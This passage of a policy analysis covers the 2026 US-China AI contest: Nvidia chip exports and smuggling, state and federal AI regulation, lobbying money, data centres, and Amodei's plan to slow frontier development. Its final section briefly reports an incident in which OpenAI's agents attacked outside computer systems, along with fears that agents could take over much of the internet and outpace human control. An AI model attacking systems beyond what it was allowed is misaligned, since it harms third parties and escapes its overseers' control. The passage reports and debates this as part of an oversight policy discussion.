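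By then Nvidia was in the middle of a smuggling scandal. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. He was back in the job when he testified to the Senate on 3 December. Six days later, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass three export-control bills within days, as part of the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The administration already refuses such sales, so the ban would mainly take the decision away from the president. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington still allows H200 sales case by case.

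China has also proposed export controls. In October 2026 its commerce ministry drafted restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or an app. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Beijing therefore wants foreigners to use Chinese AI without acquiring all the know-how behind it. American supporters of chip sales want something similar for Nvidia.

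### The argument against sales

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, gave the Senate the fullest version of this argument in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). He expects "powerful AI" to arrive before the present administration ends in January 2029. Frontier AI takes energy, talent and compute. China added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024 and trains far more scientists and engineers, so compute is the only one of the three where it meaningfully lags, and it is also the one Washington can control. Each chip sold therefore helps China with the input where it is behind, in the years when the lead matters most.

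Chhabra agrees that America should spread its technology abroad, but he wants it to export American models running on American chips in American data centres. He argues that selling only the chips would help Chinese companies run Chinese models and sell them to the rest of the world. He also expects China to buy American chips only until it can replace them, because its policy of "dual circulation" aims to end its dependence on imports while making other countries rely on its exports. He compares this with 5G telephone networks, where Chinese suppliers filled the gaps in their technology and then pushed out Western suppliers.

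### The argument for sales

Huang argues that export controls cut American companies off from a huge market and speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. In April 2026 he told an interviewer that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Programmers write software for a particular family of chips, and rewriting it for another is slow and expensive. A country full of programmers who use Nvidia's tools is therefore likely to keep buying from Nvidia. If American chips disappear, those programmers learn Huawei's tools instead, and Huawei gains the customers and revenue it needs to compete in other countries. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put the idea bluntly in July 2025, when he said that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers addicted to American technology. (Chhabra's answer was that the only addiction Beijing accepts is other countries'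 addiction to China.)

Trump's AI advisers also doubted that AGI was imminent. In August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people, David Sacks wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong. He argued that the leading models were converging in performance and that none was improving itself and leaving the others behind. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had in effect disproved. If they were right, a few extra chips would not help China gain a decisive lead through AGI, and the country with the most users would have the most influence.

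Those statements were based on a few months of model releases. Since then, Amodei has said that AI is the main reason for faster AI progress, and the best model's score on Epoch AI's index has risen above its trend. Someone who favoured chip sales because progress seemed to be levelling off in 2025 should now be less confident, though neither development proves that AGI is near.

### How the timeline changes the answer

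The two sides can be compared with the earlier formula for a lead, in which $G$ is the factor by which each side's compute and efficiency together grow in a year. If chip sales multiply China's compute by $k$ and change nothing else, the American lead shrinks by

$$\frac{\ln k}{\ln G} \text{ years.}$$

With $G$ at 15, sales that kept China's compute 10 percent higher would shorten the US lead by about two weeks, and sales that doubled it would shorten the lead by about three months. If an H200 costs $30,000 and does the work of two Chinese chips, Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales would amount to 80,000 H200s, with about 13 percent of the computing power of the chips Huawei and Cambricon planned to make in 2026. The full allowance of 200,000 for ByteDance and Tencent would equal about a third, which would shorten the lead by roughly five weeks if sales continued at that rate. Both shares probably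 overstate the increase in China's compute, because China also has chips from earlier years. However, a single laboratory with 100,000 good chips in one place could gain more than one would expect from the national total.

Losing five weeks is serious to someone who expects AGI by 2028 and thinks the leader's AI will then do the leader's research, but it hardly matters to someone who expects AGI in 2050.

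The useful life of the chips makes the disputed premise more precise. A chip sold in 2026 will be nearly worthless by about 2032, so the question for a licensing official is whether AGI will arrive before then. Let $p$ be the probability that it does, $B$ the benefit of the sales to the United States, and $D$ the expected damage if AGI arrives while China is using the chips. Selling makes sense if

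$$B > p \times D.$$

The data-centre example assumed that a lasting lead is worth $20 trillion. If the chip sales bring a benefit of $50 billion but raise the chance of losing that lead by one percentage point, $D$ is $200 billion and the break-even probability is 25 percent. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, who gives AGI about a one-in-five chance by 2039, would approve the sale, and Anthropic would refuse it. Their different estimates of the probability of AGI could lead to this disagreement even if they agreed about everything else, including how much the chips would help China.

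People's views on chip sales do not always follow from when they expect AGI. Someone who expects it soon might still support sales if smugglers would supply the same chips anyway. Someone who thinks AGI is fanciful might oppose them because China's army could use the chips for targeting. The ban before Congress best fits the expectation that AGI will arrive soon. If it becomes law in December 2026 and lasts only the 18-month minimum, it will expire in mid-2028, around when Anthropic expects its "country of geniuses".

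### Smuggled and rented chips

Huang told the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nvidia had earlier said that the Chinese military did not buy its chips. Huang also planned to tell senators that Nvidia had not knowingly sold chips to any company that diverted them (CBS News, 2026, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*). The admission went against Nvidia's interests, but prosecutors were already pursuing the Megaspeed case by then, and a denial would have convinced few people.

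Officials knew of the problem well before they acted on it. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since accused Commerce of acting too late, and Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. If Trump's guess is right, officials put a trade truce ahead of keeping compute from China, and neither side's argument about AI explains the delay.

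Chinese companies could also get American computing power without smuggling. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued guidance that selling chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary requires a licence. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) says that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Blackwell chips this way for 18 months, though officials disagreed about whether the loophole had ever existed. Other companies rented chips in Malaysia or elsewhere. BIS (2026) announced a rule against this in November and, unusually, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

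The rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China. This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. Below that limit, a Chinese company can still rent enough computing power for a modest business, but far less than a developer needs to train a frontier model. The rule also treats linked data centres as a single site, and requires licences for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

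Leaks on this scale make it hard to judge either argument by results. After four years of controls, CSIS measures the American lead in months. Opponents can say that the controls failed, and supporters can reply that nobody has yet enforced them properly. Chhabra rightly asks where the United States would be without them, but he has no answer. If distillation has kept Chinese models close, cutting off chips may widen the gap less than he expects.

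Smuggling also weakens the warning from Nvidia's side that Huawei will soon replace it, because buyers who risk prosecution for an American chip evidently do not think a Chinese one is just as good. It does support Huang's claim that Chinese developers want to stay with Nvidia. Chhabra, by contrast, overstates the American lead when he says that American designers' chips outnumber China's by about a hundred to one. If Huawei and Cambricon made the 1.25 million chips they planned for 2026, American designers would need 125 million to reach that ratio.

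### Whether sales keep China dependent

The dependence argument assumes that Chinese companies that can buy from Nvidia will buy less from Huawei, slowing Huawei's growth. That would happen if Huawei lacked customers. But if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes and is held back by poor manufacturing equipment, imports add to China's computing power without slowing Huawei. The second case fits 2026 better, since Chinese chipmakers are struggling to produce enough advanced chips. Imports could still hurt Huawei later by keeping programmers using Nvidia's software until Huawei's factories catch up.

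China's limits on H200 purchases suggest that its government isn't trying to reach AGI as soon as possible, because if it were, it would probably have taken every H200 it could get. Beijing seems to agree with Huang that imports would slow China's own chip industry, and has restricted them for that reason. Huang may therefore be right about the danger to Chinese chipmakers, while the policy he recommends fails because China won't buy freely. But the limits don't show that China is indifferent to compute. By making ByteDance and Tencent keep most of their H200s abroad, China could protect Huawei's home market and still let the two companies train on American chips.

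Nvidia's side also has trouble explaining the timing. China had been investing heavily in chips for more than a decade when Chhabra testified, so American controls did not start its drive for self-sufficiency, though they may have accelerated it. Nvidia has lost much of the Chinese market since 2023, and James says domestic chips had cornered it by August 2026. But the controls, better Chinese chips and Beijing's purchase limits all tend to reduce Nvidia's share, and nobody has separated their effects.

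### Whether controls produced efficient open models

Another objection to controls is that the scarcity of chips led Chinese developers to learn to do more with less computing power. DeepSeek used H800s, the weakened chips that Nvidia made to comply with the first controls, to train the models that shook the stock market in January 2025. Jin and colleagues looked for a broader pattern on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted how often people copied code repositories in the weeks around four American policy events: the three rounds of chip controls and the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which mainly subsidised American chip factories.

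Weekly copies per language-model repository rose by 0.143 among users classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American, a difference of one extra copy of each repository every seven or eight weeks. Jin and colleagues also found that, after the 2022 controls, Chinese research on compressing models and running them efficiently increased relative to American research.

They claim to have found an association, not proved a cause, and even the association has weaknesses. The study infers nationality from the time of day, counting everything before 18:00 as Chinese and everything later as American. GitHub's public records use Greenwich time, so most of the European working day and the morning in New York would count as Chinese. DeepSeek released its V3 model in the weeks after the December 2024 controls, and the release would have attracted Chinese programmers even without them.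 The measure of research compares numbers of contributions to papers rather than their share of the total, so it can rise just because China publishes more about AI in general. Chinese plans were also promoting open source before October 2022.

Even so, controls probably pushed some developers towards efficiency, because people economise on what they can't buy. If AGI is near, efficient methods that China publishes are less of a worry, since American laboratories can copy them and run them on far more chips. But if market share decides the contest, open Chinese models directly threaten American influence, and controls that encourage them do real harm. Jin and colleagues' evidence, whatever its strength, therefore helps Nvidia's argument more than it damages Anthropic's.

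### What each company stands to gain

| Company | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Looser controls | Sales in China, and a weaker Huawei |
| AMD | Sells some permitted chips to China | The same market |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chips, rentals and model access | Weaker Chinese competitors, and more chips left for American buyers |
| OpenAI and Google | Belong to a trade group that opposes chip tracking | Foreign customers who trust American technology |
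| ASML | The Dutch government opposes the equipment bill on its behalf | Sales of chipmaking machines to China |
| ByteDance and Tencent | Buy H200s where they can | Better chips than domestic suppliers offer |
| Huawei and Cambricon | Benefit when either government limits imports | A home market with less competition |

Nvidia currently earns little from China. H200 sales there made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The company is lobbying to regain the market it once had. In 2025, with White House support, it led a successful campaign to remove the Gain AI Act from the defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. This would have helped Anthropic, which was spending heavily on scarce computing power.

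Anthropic says it put national security ahead of near-term profit when it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and it did lose customers as a result. But Chhabra also asked Congress to consider restricting Chinese companies' access to frontier models across the industry. Such a restriction would require Anthropic's American competitors to give up the same customers.

The trade group's case against tracking chips relies entirely on market share. It told Congress in September that even the impression of deeper government control over American technology would make foreigners trust that technology less. The group may be right, and lost trust would matter a great deal in a long contest for customers. Senators were unmoved, and the Megaspeed affair gave them a more immediate reason to act. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking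 Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Elizabeth Warren says the main question is how Huang spent years raising profits at the expense of national security, and why the government let him. Congress moved because it had stopped trusting a seller, which is a reasonable ground for tougher enforcement but is not evidence of when AGI will arrive.

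## Policy dispute: regulation and data centres

In the United States, companies use the rivalry with China mainly to argue for fewer rules, faster permits and public money. Lawmakers can't easily check the argument, because it depends on what would happen in China if an American rule passed.

### The campaign against state laws

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, the first American bill to require safety tests of the most powerful models before release. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, to warn Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models rather than the most dangerous uses, so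 the veto is poor evidence that the China argument worked.

The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta has funded, made the same case nationally. According to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*, the group spent between $150,000 and $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads from February to June 2024, and at least six million people saw them. The ads warned that regulation would hurt small businesses and let China overtake the United States. One described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation", but the group did not specify which bills it opposed. The warning about small businesses hardly applied to SB 1047, given its $100 million threshold.

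In May 2025 American Edge spent a seven-figure sum on a television ad. Its message was that the future belongs to the country that dominates "both open- and closed-source artificial intelligence", according to Axios (2025). Open-source AI was probably not a concern for most viewers, but it mattered to Meta, then the best-known American company giving its models away.

The same month, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters said the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate removed the measure from the final bill by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

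Companies have a fair complaint about state laws, since 50 different testing regimes would cost more than one. That complaint supports a single national rule. A ten-year ban on state laws, with no national rule to replace them, would have removed the testing requirements as well as the duplication.

### Election money

AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave over $180 million to super PACs and non-profit groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they act independently of candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. It drew on both the rivalry and deployment rationales when it promised to oppose policies that stifle innovation, "enable China to gain global AI superiority" or hold back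 AI's benefits, as Fortune (2025) reported.

| Group | Known money | Source of the money | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Lighter regulation |
| Build American AI, its non-profit offshoot | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Federal rules instead of state ones |
| American Edge Project | $38 million in 2019–20, $47.5 million in 2021–22 | Meta for the first sum, undisclosed for the second | Against "anti-innovation" laws |
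| American Technology Excellence Project | "Tens of millions" | Meta | Against state rules that could help China |
| Public First Action | $40 million | Anthropic | Safety rules |

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) gives the figures for Leading the Future and Public First Action, and OODA Loop gives those for Meta's newer committee. Anthropic stipulated that its gifts to a Public First non-profit must not pay for elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Public First Action still gave $24.3 million to election committees. It does not have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell whose money that was.

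Voters heard very little about this. Koltai examined more than 300 online ad campaigns and found that they often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one ad that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's MAGA movement and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Groups that Public First Action funded also praised or attacked Trump depending on the audience. The China argument did reach the public through social media influencers, whom Build American AI reportedly paid to present Chinese AI as a threat (IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*).

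The donors got less than they hoped for. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The candidate they spent the most on in the general election lost in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, also counts cryptocurrency committees and finds that the side backed by the AI and cryptocurrency groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called.

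Public First overstated its side's success when it called the results a crushing blow to the campaign against regulation. Democrats won control of Congress that night, so many Republicans would have lost anyway, and ads that never mentioned AI can't have tested what voters think of AI rules.

### From a safety rule to a Chinese victory

The claim that a safety rule would let China win requires four things to be true: the rule slows American developers, the slowdown is large enough to matter, it helps China, and the resulting harm is greater than the harm the rule prevents.

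Rules can slow developers by using up their resources or by making them wait. If a rule takes up a fraction $f$ of a developer's computing power, the earlier formula for a lead implies a delay of

$$\frac{-\ln(1-f)}{\ln G} \text{ years,}$$

where $G$ is again the yearly growth in compute and efficiency combined. With $G$ at 15, the delays are short.

| What the rule requires | Delay |
|---|---|
| 1% of computing power | 1 to 2 days |
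| 5% | 1 week |
| 10% | 2 weeks |
| A three-month review before release | 3 months, for release only |

Paperwork and testing would therefore have to be extremely expensive to set a large developer back even a month. Waiting for a review is a more serious problem, particularly if the review also covers use inside the company, where the developer could be using a new model to help build the next one.

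The third step depends on China's own rules. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks wrote that President Biden had "hamstrung" American companies with his executive order on AI without asking whether China would do the same. But since August 2023, China has required developers to file their algorithms with the government and pass a security assessment before offering chatbots to the public. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while officials assessed it.

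Beijing eased its final rules for chatbots to protect development, dropping a plan to license every service in advance. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. The rules also require models to respect "core socialist values", but this requirement does not test whether a model can help someone make a weapon. China's example shows that a country can regulate chatbots and stay close to the frontier, but it provides little evidence about the cost of testing for catastrophic risks.

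The last step is to put a value on safety. Suppose a two-week delay lowers the chance of a lasting American lead by a tenth of a percentage point. If that lead is worth $20 trillion, as in the data-centre example, the rule costs $20 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, the rule breaks even if it cuts the chance of one by 0.02 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, but the China argument leaves out the value of reducing that risk.

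### The case in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the policy of dropping safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if a temporary speed-up produces a lasting lead, the rules seriously slow development, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment removes.

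Abiri has good evidence on whether a lead in AI lasts. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. At the time, the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China. He attributes the convergence to cheaper methods, published models and researchers who change jobs.

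The evidence on whether regulation slows companies down is much weaker. Britain's financial regulator lets firms try new products under supervision, and those firms won approval 40 percent faster than usual, but this compares two forms of regulation rather than regulation with none. American drug reviews fell from a median of 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let the regulator charge companies fees, but a ten-month review of an AI model could use up the entire American lead. Abiri also cites, as evidence about AI, a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors called clear rules the main driver of growth in digital assets, which usually means cryptocurrencies. He concedes that bad rules are costly. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most.

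On security, Abiri argues that a country that abandons its AI safeguards is endangered by its own systems as well as its rival's in each of three periods. In the near term, he expects unregulated AI to spread disinformation and help hackers. Later it could guide small groups through making biological weapons, and eventually a race to AGI could leave nobody in control of the result.

Supporters of deregulation can also cite the evidence that leads in AI are short. If the United States is six months ahead of China, a three-month review uses up half of its lead. And if dangerous abilities spread within months whatever anyone does, an American rule prevents less harm, because a terrorist can soon download a Chinese model instead.

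The first point is convincing only to someone who thinks six months could be decisive, as in the strong version of the rivalry rationale. But an untested model is also most dangerous if AGI is that near.

The second point is harder to answer, and it favours rules that work whichever country built the model. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, which protects people whether the customer used an American or a Chinese model. Testing only American models would mainly delay the harm, though a few months could be enough to patch software or prepare a vaccine.

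### The bills of late 2026

House committees had passed eleven AI bills by September 2026, but the full House had not voted on any of them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators did not expect to vote soon on their own bills either, including John Kennedy's for an AI "kill switch" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

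*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Binding standards, and liability for harm that models cause unintentionally |

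Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Eighteen months earlier, the House had voted to suspend those laws for a decade. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The Trump administration has also moved towards safety checks. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as in effect writing the administration's current practice into law, and a White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Officials who once cited the race with China to oppose safety rules have evidently decided that some checks are worth the time. They may still be right to worry about delay. Whether the MONITOR Act slowed American developers would depend largely on how long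 the regulator had to decide on each approval and what happened if it missed the deadline.

### Federal help for data centres

The Senate version applied the ten-year ban only to states that accepted federal money for AI. *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a June 2025 summary from the Senate Commerce Committee, describes $500 million in funding for AI systems and infrastructure. States that took a share would have had to suspend enforcement of their AI restrictions for ten years.

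Of the $500 million, $25 million was for negotiating bulk discounts. Fifty states sharing the rest equally would have received $9.5 million each. The whole fund equals about six hours of the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026. A sum that small could not have changed the contest with China, and the rivalry served mainly to justify the condition attached to the money. The committee's summary left out who would pay for the power stations and land that new data centres need.

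Companies asked for more than this. In its 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic warned that developers might have to move abroad if the United States did not supply enough energy, and that authoritarian governments were already courting them. Trump's order on data-centre permits, signed that July, shortened federal environmental reviews, opened federal land, and allowed the Commerce Department to offer loans, grants and loan guarantees.

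OpenAI asked the White House for public guarantees in March 2025. In November its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government backstop could make borrowing cheaper. After a public outcry she withdrew the remark, and Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. Guarantees appeal to both governments and companies because they cost nothing upfront, but taxpayers pay if demand for AI disappoints.

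### A local dispute in Louisiana

The reasons given for Meta's data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, have varied with the audience. State officials promoted it as a $10 billion investment that would bring about 500 permanent jobs to a poor farming district. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told the public that the site, which Meta calls Hyperion, was part of a plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing for superintelligence. The state's utility regulator had to decide whether the local power company, Entergy, could build three gas-fired power stations to supply the site, at a cost of about $3.2 billion.

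Consumer and environmental groups objected that Meta had committed to 15 years of payments for power stations that would last 30 or more. The regulator approved the plan in August 2025 by four votes to one. It also let Entergy spread the cost of a $550 million transmission line across its customers. The state gave data centres sales tax relief on their equipment.

The length of the contract affects who bears the risk that demand for AI proves temporary. If Entergy recovered the $3.2 billion in equal payments over 30 years at 7 percent interest, about $2.3 billion would still be outstanding after 15 years. If Meta then left, Entergy would have to find another large customer or ask households to pay. Louisiana's residents would therefore carry part of the risk, much as taxpayers do under a public guarantee. A contract as long as the life of the power stations would have left that risk with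 Meta, which also gains if the AGI or deployment rationale turns out to be right.

### Blaming China for the opposition

Seventy percent of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area, mainly because of the environment and quality of life, according to a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center. Voters' anger helped shape several important midterm races (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). An AI advocacy group had already begun campaigning for data centres in battleground states in August (Curi, 2026, *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*).

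Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, has blamed China for the opposition, saying that Chinese propagandists were running a co-ordinated push to persuade Americans to stop building data centres. Part of this is true. In its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), OpenAI described a covert network of Chinese origin that campaigned against American data centres, and said it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts connected with the network.

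OpenAI also found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond the network's own activity. The operators were exploiting worries about energy prices that Americans already had. OpenAI needs data centres and would have benefited from reporting that foreigners had stirred up the protests, so its finding that they mostly had not is believable. Legislators who think Beijing has misled the objectors will still have to tell them who pays for new transmission lines.

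## Policy dispute: the 2026 proposals to slow AI development

In the disputes over chips and regulation, people who expected AGI soon mostly wanted the United States to move faster or to hold China back. In September 2026 Dario Amodei used the same expectation to argue that American companies, including his own, should slow down.

### How the AGI rationale changed direction

After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI could arrive by 2026 or 2027, that time was short, and that the first task was to make sure democracies led. In June 2026 Amodei proposed aircraft-style rules for frontier models, which would require tests and let the government block releases. He also wanted democracies to form a coalition that would share chips and deny them to adversaries. He thought AI might one day need stricter rules, more like those for nuclear material, but that it was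 too early to write them.

Three months later he had decided that development itself must slow, because he had changed his mind about two premises of the AGI rationale. AI was already speeding up AI research, which left developers less time to find a model's faults before using it to build the next one. He had also become less confident that developers could keep such systems under control at the current pace. He had not lowered his estimate of AGI's value or pushed back the date he expected it to arrive.

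Someone who badly wants AGI can accept this argument. Suppose that a year's delay costs 5 percent of AGI's value $V$, and that a catastrophe would be four times as bad as AGI would be good, so that $L = 4V$. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is then worth

$$0.01 \times (V + L) = 0.05V,$$

which pays for the year. A shareholder who requires a return of 10 percent and ignores everyone else's losses would want the year to cut the risk by ten points. The case for slowing down is therefore much stronger for a government than for an investor, even if they agree about the technology.

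### The September plan

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. His first reason for slowing down was that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry and could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. His second was the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He said other companies, including Anthropic, had had similar but less serious incidents.

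In 2023 he thought a slowdown would be pointless because researchers could have done little with the extra time. Models then could not deceive people or act on their own well enough for anyone to study how they might go wrong. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers have plenty to study in current models, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger.

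The plan would not stop training. It has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
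2. **Co-ordination among democracies.** Developers agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, so Amodei asked the government for a waiver.
3. **Global co-ordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators matter most for the later steps, because a company that has agreed to limit its pace of AI development needs a way to check that its competitors are keeping to the same limit.

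In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. He considers these measures part of the same plan because, as Bauschard explains, he thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A longer lead therefore gives them more time for safety. The plan combines the AGI rationale with the strong version of the rivalry rationale, and it depends on both the chip controls and the evaluators.

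### Who agreed and who objected

Shortly before the essay appeared, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). He then promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Altman accepted that more attention to safety would involve a trade-off, but thought it worth making to preserve confidence that American companies were developing increasingly capable AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026). His reasoning starts from the AGI rationale but is also commercial, because a company that loses the public's trust may also lose customers and permits. Elon Musk supported the proposal too.

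A joint slowdown would hurt each of these companies much less than slowing down alone. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed one, and asks why the industry should be trusted to police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, so he wants rules imposed from outside the industry. It is reasonable to suspect that Anthropic wanted to protect its lead, but a similar motive explains Altman's support less well, since OpenAI had more to lose from an agreement that kept the companies in their current order.

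David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, said that developers should make their own products safe and slow down on their own if necessary. He told an interviewer that asking for an antitrust waiver felt like bargaining over a basic duty, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). He preferred product liability, which makes companies pay for harm from defective products, to a system of government approval (Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). Like the deployment rationale, this position treats AI as a powerful but ordinary product. Liability works well when a company can pay for the damage, but it protects much less against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth or leave nobody to sue. Sacks did support independent audits, so he was closer to Amodei's first step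 than his tone suggested.

President Trump opposed a slowdown on grounds of rivalry. On 14 September he telephoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and put him on speakerphone. Trump called the fears about AI a hoax, suggested that the push to slow down was political or a Chinese scheme, and said that whoever won at AI would win everything, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) made a similar case. If AI is that powerful, losing control of it should be as alarming as losing to a rival. Trump's position is consistent only if he thinks AI can decide a contest between great powers but poses little danger to whoever builds it.

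Huang agreed with Trump but gave more detailed reasons, reported by the Korean journalist 황 (2026) in *젠슨 황, 트럼프와 공개 통화*. Huang said the country did not have to choose between safety and leadership. He argued that companies could handle failures of control as engineers handle other faults, by finding the cause, improving the process and monitoring more closely. Using AI to improve AI did not alarm him, because he said developers test each model before release. He saw no adequate scientific basis for numerical estimates of the chance of extinction, and recalled incorrect forecasts that AI would soon replace radiologists.

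Those arguments mostly support the deployment rationale, as does Huang's prediction that demand for AI will bring investment in memory, power grids and construction. He also made the modest version of the rivalry rationale, warning that China has many engineers and a strong manufacturing base and is catching up fast. His point about testing does not fully answer Amodei's worry about models that companies use internally before release. Nvidia would also sell fewer chips if its customers slowed down.

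China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's help in slowing AI while trying to cut off its chip supply and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The ministry treated a company executive's essay as American policy, but Trump denounced the proposed slowdown that same day and suspected that it served Beijing.

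### From the hotline to Anthropic's delay

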